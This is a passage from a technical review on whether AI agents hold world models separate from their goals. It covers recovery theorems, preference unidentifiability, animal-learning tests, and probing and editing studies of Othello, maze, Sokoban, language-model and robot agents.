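Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random. Such an agent might step left on 70% of occasions and right on the other 30%, so the experimenter looks for the value of $k$ at which the more common choice changes. With $N$ attempts, the error is at most

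$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With 25 attempts, $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that never acts at random. The extension also requires $\delta$ to be less than one half, because an agent that knows nothing about the floor could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent.

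Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks identical. Such an agent may never know where it is, but because the goals have no time limit, it can wander at random after its first action and will eventually make all the required attempts. It therefore only needs to know which goal is more likely to succeed. It may also succeed without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the true states of the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if agents were penalised for being slow.

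The goals can also be simpler. With 25 attempts, the goals of Richens and colleagues cover more than 33 million possible orders of success and failure, while Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, such as "succeed seven times in a row" or "fail once". If steps succeed with probability 0.8, seven successes in a row (0.21) are slightly more likely than one failure (0.20), but eight in a row (0.17) are less likely. An optimal agent therefore bets on seven successes but not on eight, and those two choices alone show that the probability is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

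### Why the theorem does not establish separate parts

The method gives the same answer for any two networks that make the same choices. A network could store a table with one row for each value of $k$: "left" for 0 to 19 and "right" for 20 to 25. An experimenter could recover the figure of 0.8 from the row where the entries change, although the network doesn't store that figure anywhere. If the floor got worse and steps succeeded only 60% of the time, somebody would have to rewrite the rows for 15 to 19. Those rows are also the agent's choices, so nobody could update this network's world model without changing its policy.

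Another network might store 0.8 in one place, calculate the binomial probabilities and choose the more likely goal. It would make exactly the same choices, and an engineer could update it by changing one number. The theorem guarantees that a world model can be recovered from both networks, but only the network that stores 0.8 has a separate mechanism for that model.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge showing only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also recover the true probabilities of the environment, which may differ from whatever the agent relies on internally. A variant of the theorem does recover the agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it.

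If a generative model predicts observations as well as actions, an experimenter could recover one world model from its choices and another from its predictions, and compare them. If the two disagreed, the network would not be basing all its choices on the predictions it outputs. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because two separate models of the same world will agree if both are accurate. Agreement would be more informative if both made the same unusual mistakes.

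### Goals and ways of pursuing them

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the agent competently pursues the goal the experimenter gives it. An agent that knew the floor perfectly but always chose the less likely goal would produce misleading answers. If an observer does not know the agent's goals and cannot assume it is competent, even complete knowledge of its behaviour is not enough to infer those goals.

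*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into two parts: a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. It assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the world works. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy.

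For example, suppose there is a coin behind one of two doors, and an agent always opens the door with the coin. At least three explanations fit:

| Score for opening the coin's door | Score for opening the other door | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest score |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest score |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and opens the coin's door |

Moving the coin doesn't show which kind of agent is present, because all of them will follow it to the other door. Behaviour in longer tasks can also be explained by supposing that the agent gets a point for every action it takes, which would imply that a chess player who loses by a blunder wanted to blunder.

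People usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The explanation in which the scores play no part is barely longer than that program, because it adds only a reward of zero. The perverse agent, which hates the coin and picks the worst option, is the sensible agent with two minus signs added, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

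The most reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour may be considerably longer than the others, because it would have to specify all of the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay for chocolate or wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the reasonable explanation is longer, and they state this as a conjecture. Their proofs about the other explanations also depend on the choice of programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short.

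People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

This result complicates tests of the planner view. On that view, changing a network's preferences should leave its predictions intact. To test this, an experimenter must first identify the preferences, but the same behaviour is consistent with many different preferences, and with having none.

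### Tests from animal psychology

Psychologists have tried for about a century to find out whether animals have a model of the world, without being able to ask them for predictions. They usually teach an animal one new fact and see whether it adjusts its other behaviour without further practice.

Tolman and Honzik studied latent learning in rats in 1930. Rats that found food at the end of a maze every day gradually made fewer wrong turns. Other rats found no food for the first ten days and improved much less. Once the experimenters started leaving food for this second group, it soon did as well as the rats that had always had it. The second group had apparently learned the layout of the maze before having any reason to use it.

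In devaluation experiments, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make it ill after it eats that food away from the lever. Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981 that these rats pressed the lever less. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned by trial and error that pressing it was no longer worthwhile. But after very long training, rats may keep pressing out of habit.

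A third kind of test distinguishes changes in rewards from changes in transitions. Suppose room A leads through hall C to room E, which holds 10 points, and room B leads through hall D to room F, which holds one. The learner discovers that A is the better place to start. It then spends some time starting from the halls, while the experimenter either swaps the points in E and F or swaps the exits so that C leads to F and D leads to E. Either change makes B the better place to start. The experimenter then checks whether the learner chooses B without having gone back to either starting room.

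A "model-free" learner stores only the value of each choice. After either kind of swap, its stored value for A is still 10 because nothing has happened in A to change it, so the learner fails. A "model-based" learner stores where each room leads and recalculates the total, so it passes in both cases.

A third kind of learner uses the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each state $s$, it stores how often it expects to visit every other state $s'$ in the future, giving later visits less weight:

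$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s') \,\Big|\, s_0=s\right], \qquad V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), this learner expects one visit to E and none to F when it starts from A. When the points change, it multiplies the same expected visits by the new rewards, so the value of A falls from 10 to 1 and the learner correctly switches to B. When the exits change, it learns the new routes from the halls, but its stored prediction for A still includes a visit to E, so it keeps choosing A.

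| Learner | Latent learning | Devaluation | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores only values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stores expected future visits | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stores each transition and plans | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table describes the simplest version of each learner. A learner that mentally replayed its old journeys through A and B after visiting the halls could update its stored values or expected visits and pass more of the tests. People seem to use a mixture of strategies. In a 2017 experiment similar to the one with the rooms, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to changed transitions, but less well than to changed rewards.

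The successor representation matters here because it mixes the agent with the world. Expected visits depend both on where each action leads and on which actions the agent usually takes. The one-step probabilities behind them are

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

In the corridor, the probability of moving one square right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is the number Network B stores. A change in either the agent's habit or the floor would change this number. So a learner can pass latent learning and devaluation tests without a world model separate from its policy, even though its rewards are separate from both.

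Changing the transitions is a better test because it rules out the simplest learners of this kind. An experimenter could run it on a language model by describing the rooms in a prompt and later saying that the exits have moved. If the model then chose B, it would have combined the old and new facts correctly. But it might have done so with components that also serve other purposes, so passing would not show that it had a separate world model.

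### Good directions from a bad map

One advantage of studying generative models rather than rats is that researchers can collect millions of predictions from them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". The team used three kinds of journey: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

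The networks scored very well on the usual measures. Almost all of the next turns they rated most likely were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Linear probes could identify the current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without any representation of the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

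They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The compression score measures how often this held in the network's predictions. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuation will be legal after one but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of these differences that appeared in the network's predictions, and distinction precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that were real.

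| Training journeys | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk network's directions. The map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. They then drew a second map from correct directions, with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors do not explain the strange streets.

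Some of the low scores could reflect the policy instead of the map. The networks learned from sequences of turns, and a turn can be missing from those sequences because no street exists there or because the turn would make a bad route. Vafa and colleagues counted a network as accepting a turn only if it gave the turn a probability above 1%. A network with a perfect map that had learned to take only shortest routes would give many legal turns less than that, so its map would appear to be missing those streets.

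This explanation works less well for the random walks, which include plenty of inefficient turns, because the network trained on them still failed the compression test half the time. It also doesn't explain what happened when the team forced detours, since a driver with a good map and a strong preference for short routes would find another way. The team did this by randomly replacing some of the network's choices with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With no detours, the network trained on altered street lengths completed 96% of its journeys legally. This fell to 64% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 4% with a 10% chance.

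The failures are compatible with the theorem about capable agents. These networks were good at one family of goals, under conditions like those in their training data. The theorem applies only to agents that do well on goals that include many repeated attempts at the same transition, and a network that gets lost after a detour is unlikely to do well on those.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models of the time, using puzzles with clues about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating orders possible, it treated the same further statements as possible after both in only 21% of cases.

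### Trying to force an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a chess-playing network sound if it selects a legal move after every possible legal sequence of moves. This definition requires no probability threshold, and a single illegal move shows that a network is unsound. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on either random games or games played by people and chess programs. An adversary then played White against each network, choosing legal moves to provoke an illegal reply.

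None of the networks was sound. The most effective adversary chose whichever move led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained to predict moves in 10 million random games, while an adversary that played random legal moves succeeded 67% of the time. Training data made a large difference, as random legal moves succeeded only 11% of the time against a network trained on 16 million human games.

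Soundness is a demanding standard, and a person playing without seeing the board might also fail it. An illegal move after a carefully chosen sequence shows that the network's record of the board is unreliable, or that the network doesn't always use that record. It doesn't show that the network has no record.

Another adversary chose moves that made a linear probe of the network's board representation misread the position as badly as possible. If the network used the information the probe read, these moves should have been especially likely to cause mistakes. But against all 12 networks trained on random games, this adversary was less successful than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board positions their probes read had no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

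### Learning new tasks about the same world

These experiments test a network on the task it learned in training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would use the same world model to learn something new. They gave each state of a small world a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few labelled sequences. If the network organises its knowledge by state, it should give the same label to new sequences that end in the same state, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different states. They repeated this with many random labellings and scored each tendency, with 1 as the best possible score.

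One test world was a corridor of five squares with a wall at each end. A transformer trained on random walks in it always predicted legal moves, but on the new tasks it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that lead to the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, a trained transformer did no better on either measure than one that started the new tasks with random weights.

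Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group states by which moves were legal. The three middle squares of the corridor all allow a step in either direction, so a network that represents only the legal next moves would not distinguish them. When the team trained an Othello network to reconstruct the whole board, it often misplaced pieces, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed the same moves as the real ones.

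For a harder test, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They searched for formulas to summarise the network's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the predicted force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance.

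These tests measure how a network learns new tasks, so they don't settle what it already represents. A network might represent the correct position and still rely on something else when it learns from a few examples. The orbit result also depended on how the team presented the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were adjacent.

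*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the released network and found that its symbols encoded position only roughly. The best linear readout matched the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. It would be hard to calculate a force from distances on such a distorted map.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions to keep small errors from building up. Given a long history of a planet's positions, these networks fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve. When the researchers let them see only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of Newtonian forces instead. An ellipse and a force law can both predict the same orbit, so the researchers had to look inside the networks to find out which one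 each had learned.

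## What edits to internal representations show

A probe can find information that a network never uses. If overwriting that information changes the output, that is better evidence that the network uses it. Two kinds of edit together can test for a separable agent and world model. A world edit changes how the network represents some fact, such as where a wall is. A goal edit changes the outcome the network's actions are directed toward. After each edit, the experimenter measures which actions the network chooses and which observations it predicts for actions that the experimenter supplies.

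If the agent and world model are separable, and the agent plans with the world model, the results should look like this:

| | Predicted observations, for a given action | Chosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| World edit | Change | Change |
| Goal edit | Stay the same | Change |

The goal edit's effect on predictions matters most. A network without a separate agent and world model could easily change its choices after either edit, but it would be more surprising if its forecasts for every action stayed exactly the same after a goal edit.

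### The test in the corridor

Suppose the cautious version of Network A can prefer either end of the corridor. It steps towards the preferred end with probability 0.9 on a good floor and 0.5 on a bad one. It passes the test:

| | Predicted chance that a rightward step succeeds | Chance of stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| World edit: the floor is worse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal edit: the left end is better | 0.8 | 0.1 |

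The experimenter has to fix the action before asking for a prediction. Otherwise, the goal edit lowers the network's predicted probability of moving one square right from 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, even though its model of the floor hasn't changed. The drop comes entirely from the probability of choosing to step right, which falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

The world edit must also change a fact that affects the choice. The floor doesn't affect how the original Network A steps, so making the floor worse would change its predictions but not its actions, even though its parts are separate. To allow for the simulator view, the simulated character should also be able to observe the fact.

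In Network B, which stores only the four joint probabilities, the result depends heavily on the choice of edit. Suppose an experimenter tries to make the network step left more often by raising the entry for successful leftward steps from 0.08 to 0.72 and then rescaling all four entries to add up to one. The chance of stepping right falls from 0.90 to 0.55, but the predicted chance that a leftward step succeeds also rises from 0.80 to 0.97, so the edit seems to have failed to change the choice of action alone. If the experimenter instead multiplies both leftward entries by nine before rescaling, the chance of stepping right falls to 0.50 and the predicted chance of success stays at 0.80 for each action. One failed edit therefore doesn't show that a network lacks separable parts. A successful edit can also mislead if it pushes the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

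*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for world edits. An edit must produce the whole predicted sequence of events that would follow from the new fact, not just change the network's next output. The result must also differ from the results of making no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target.

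### Othello and the maze

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from random legal games of the board game Othello. A non-linear probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 20.4% for a linear probe. The team then made a world edit by adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched a different board. The network then picked moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have led to it.

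In 2023 Neel Nanda found that a linear probe works well after all if it distinguishes "my disc" from "your disc" instead of black from white. Reversing the network's activations along a single direction often changed its moves to suit a new board, although the edit needed some tuning and Nanda tried it only on individual examples.

These edits show that the network uses its representation of the board. But Othello-GPT's only kind of output is the next move, which we can call either a prediction or an action, so the result belongs in both cells of the top row or in neither. Counting Black's moves as actions and White's as observations probably wouldn't separate the two, because the "mine" and "yours" representation suggests that the network handles both players the same way. There is also no goal to edit, because the players in its training games moved at random.

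In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that clearly acts. It was trained with reinforcement learning to guide an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. In the training mazes, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

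About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Eleven of these channels tracked the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, the team replaced the eleven channels with their values from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

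The team could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the agent's move probabilities along the direct path to a target square, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in parts of the network they didn't find.

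Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the location of the cheese is also a fact about the maze. An agent that still wanted the cheese but was wrong about its location would behave the same way. Another of their edits is similarly ambiguous. They recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was choosing a move. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but they found that the edit often amounted to hiding the cheese from the network. A clearer goal edit would make the agent avoid the cheese without changing its represented location. The experiments also measured only actions, so they provide no evidence about predictions.

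### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible, and good players have to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network with no built-in world model had learned to look ahead. Their agent has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board, and each layer updates three times before every move.

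They looked for two concepts, which they defined for each square of the board:

- The approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- The push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

They trained linear probes to read these concepts from the agent's activations at a single square. To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, they trained similar probes on the raw board, which did far worse. Adding the neighbouring squares as input helped the raw-board probes a lot but made little difference to the activation probes, so the agent seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

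The decoded plans usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, they edited them. A linear probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". The researchers added this vector to the activations $g$ at square $(x,y)$:

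$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short one. The edits wrote "never" on squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level the long way:

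| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were similar in size to the probes' vectors, and their success varied widely from one set to another. They worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The probes' vectors worked much more often, especially in the last layer. This is strong evidence that the agent has an internal plan and acts on it.

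This is weaker evidence of a world model, because both concepts describe what will happen if the agent follows its plan. Bush and colleagues point out that one must watch the agent play the whole level to determine a concept's correct value for a square. Suppose the agent can push a box to its target by going up and then right, or right and then up. If it switches from the first route to the second, the push direction for the box's square changes from "up" to "right", although the boxes and walls are the same. The concept resembles the successor representation, which also combines where actions lead with which actions the agent takes.

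The Sokoban edits therefore fit neither row of the test, because they changed a plan, which includes both a choice and its expected result. A proper world edit would make the network represent a wall that isn't there. The experimenter would then need a probe for where a box would go after any push, including pushes the agent would never make.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got results closer to those predictions in another agent with the same design. They found that individual channels store the plan, so they could edit it without probes. In 10,000 situations, they measured how often an edit made the agent take a different move that they had chosen. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits made with a probe. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The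 probes also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't control it.

If the channel for pushing right is active at one square, a small set of the weights that build the plan activates it at the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. Other signals cancel the activation at walls. Together these weights work as part of a transition model, a rule for how each action changes the board.

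But the same weights also hold some of the agent's preferences. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so the agent tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Its preference for short routes isn't stored separately either. The training reward penalised every move, but the plan's activations don't record the length of a route. The weights extend each path by a few squares at a time, so a short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one can. Changing the weights to remove this preference would risk changing the agent's predictions of where boxes go.

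This is good evidence for the mixed view, at least for preferences about routes. The agent's choice of targets may be easier to separate, because a few other channels mostly represent where the targets are. Moving a target in those channels might change the plan without changing the transition weights. However, a target's location, like the cheese's, is also a fact about the board.

### Edits to language models

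In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar problems to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time.

A non-linear probe identified the contents of squares with up to 75.7% accuracy, while a linear one reached 39.1% on maps of the same size. The probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest maps. After the model had written out its reasoning, the map became harder to decode, but the next move became easier to decode.

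The researchers checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. Some of these would match by chance, since there are only four moves to choose from. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves fit the real map and 82.5% fit the decoded one, so the probe was missing or distorting some of what the model used.

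The researchers also took pairs of 7 × 7 maps that differed in where the agent or the goal was, so that no move was right on both, and copied activations from the model's run on one map into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer changed it when they copied the positions holding the map or the position just before the answer. In 144 control runs where the right move was the same on both maps, the model's move never changed.

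Copying the activations from every layer at the map's positions is close to giving the model a different map, so we learn little from it about where the model keeps the information or whether any part is separate. The researchers also measured only the chosen move. They could have asked the language model where a given step would lead, which isn't possible with the maze and Sokoban networks.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) instead edited facts and asked about them. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Within a three-dimensional subspace, opposite relations such as above and below had nearly opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" gave almost exactly the direction for "above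 and right". The match was much weaker in the full activation space, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match.

They then added one of the six directions to the model's activations just before it answered a question about where an object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 trials. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

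This result only partly fills the cell for the effect of world edits on predictions, because the model's output gave an object's location, not what would follow from an action. Tehenan and colleagues say they did not study movement. The edit may also have made the word "left" more likely without changing where the model represented the object. A question that required inference, such as what a hand would touch first if it moved left from the table, would help test whether the represented location had changed.

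### Robots that imagine the future

World action models seem ideal for the test because they generate both a video of the future and a robot's actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several designs. In one, a video model generates an image of the near future and a second model finds the actions that would lead to it. In another, a single model generates the video and actions together. Many of these systems start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video and a set of actions remain.

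*GreenWAM* (2026) reports that in scenes with random changes, its robot succeeded 85% of the time when its imagined video was most accurate and 27% when it was least accurate. But a confusing scene could make the video and the actions worse independently, so this correlation doesn't show that the actions depend on the video.

To find out, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, interfered with the imagined future while two of their models were choosing actions. They left the representation of the present alone. In some trials they mixed noise into the imagined frames, and in others they swapped two frames so that the future ran backwards. At the strongest settings, the results were:

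| Edit to the imagined future | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: change in actions | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Reversed order: change in actions | 2.3–2.4% | 12.8–14.4% |
| Reversed order: fall in success rate | 6.1–11.1% | 24.2–32.4% |

Noise did not substantially change the success rate in either condition. Tang and colleagues conclude that the imagined future affects actions, mainly through the order of events, and that its exact content matters little.

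The conclusion about content may be too strong. Noise made up at most half of the mixture, so the policy may still have been able to extract the information it needed. A better test would have been to insert a clear forecast of a different future, such as the cup sliding to the left. The robot's hand following that forecast would have shown that the content matters, while the hand staying on course would have been better evidence than the noise result that it doesn't.

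*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why damaging the finished video might have little effect. The study compared matched robots with and without access to a representation of the future while acting. On familiar tasks, the two did about equally well, succeeding 97.8% of the time with access and 96.9% without. When the camera, lighting, layout or other conditions changed, the success rates were 67.7% with access and 53.8% without. On new tasks that the robots had seen only in videos without action labels, the rates were 69.9% with access and 5.9% without.

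The team then stopped removing noise from a robot's imagined video after the first of the usual ten steps. In one set of tasks, this kept almost all of the advantage, and the other nine steps added at most 1.8 percentage points. The policy evidently relies on the network's early processing of the future and gains little from the finished video. This early processing may still contain a forecast, because the network has to estimate the future frames before it can remove any noise from them. If so, edits to the finished video would miss the forecast that the policy uses.

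*Fast-WAM* (2026) found that a robot could skip video prediction at run time with little loss, while removing it from training did much more harm. The paper suggested that video prediction helps mainly during training. Zhou and colleagues used the same basic design and found the same on familiar tasks, but not on unfamiliar ones.

Robot models could also show whether predictions depend on the goal. Let $z$ be the future video, $o$ the present observation, $a$ the robot's actions and $\ell$ the instruction. If the predictions are independent of the goal, then for any two instructions $\ell$ and $\ell'$,

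$$P(z \mid o, a, \ell) = P(z \mid o, a, \ell').$$

Some designs let the instruction affect the predicted video directly, as well as through the actions. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) describes a model with separate "experts" for video and actions, but both receive the instruction directly. Tang and colleagues also include the instruction when they train models to predict the results of given actions. In Dreamer 4, by contrast, the task can affect the predicted video only through the actions. An experimenter could test for a direct effect by fixing the actions, changing "pick up the cup" to "push the cup away", and checking whether the predicted video changes. The two instructions should mention only things the robot can already see, because an instruction that reveals a hidden object ought to change the prediction.

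Results from two papers suggest that some models would fail. In one *MiraBench* (2026) case, the instruction specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a world model adapted to a scene using only successful examples. An automatic measure classed its predictions as success-like for 65 of 71 action sequences that had really failed. That measure may be too harsh. In a smaller set of 15 failures, it classed 13 predictions as successes, compared with 8 by majority judgment. After further training that included failures, the number by majority judgment fell to zero.

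These models seem to predict what the people who recorded the data were trying to achieve. But a world model completely separate from any agent would make the same mistake if its training data contained no failures, and the improvement after retraining suggests that the data caused most of the error. Changing the instruction while keeping the actions fixed would test the two explanations, because a model that had merely learned from too few failures should overpredict success equally whatever the instruction.

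### Cells that remain untested

| System | World edit: predictions | World edit: actions | Goal edit: predictions for a given action | Goal edit: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Change, but the same output as the action | Change, but the same output as the prediction | Untested | Untested |
| Maze network | Untested | Change, if the cheese's location counts as a fact | Untested | Change, if the cheese's location counts as a goal |
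| Sokoban agents | Untested | Untested; edits to plans change actions | Untested | Untested |
| Language model on a grid | Untested | Change, if the edit covers every layer | Untested | Change, if the edit covers every layer and the goal's location counts as a goal |
| Spatial language model | Reported positions change | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Robot models | Untested | Untested; edits to the imagined future change actions | Untested | Untested |

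None of these experiments measured whether a goal edit changes predictions for a given action, which is the test that best distinguishes a separable system from a mixed one. None measured predictions and actions separately after the same world edit, either. The evidence that goal edits change actions is weaker than it looks, because in every case the experimenters moved the thing the agent wanted without changing what it wanted.

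*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) comes closest to the full test. It describes a model that predicts where other agents are going. The model has one channel for an agent's beliefs and another for its desires. The experimenters edit each channel separately, then check the model's new prediction against a simulated agent with the same altered beliefs or desires. However, they measure both edits by their effect on the same output, the agent's predicted goal, and the beliefs and desires are those of an agent the model observes, not the model's own.

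The language model on a grid would be convenient for the full test. An experimenter could look for an edit that makes it represent a wall to the agent's right. The edited model would then choose a move and, in a separate run, predict where the agent would end up after a step to the right. For the goal edit, the map could include a key as well as the goal square. Arghal and colleagues found that their model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, so it may already have some tendency to seek keys, which an edit could strengthen. The edit should make the model head for the key without changing where its internal map places the key or the goal square, and its prediction for a step to the right should stay the same.

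## What lesion studies of neural networks have found

Lesions are easier to carry out than edits because the experimenter only has to decide what to remove, not what to replace it with. Several studies from 2026 report lesions that impaired some abilities but not others, in networks that weren't designed to have separate parts. The studies mostly separate language from reasoning, or one task from another, so they apply to agents and world models only by analogy.

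### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models separate the same abilities as the human brain does. They gave 46 tasks to six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks were about language, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine about the physical world and nine about people.

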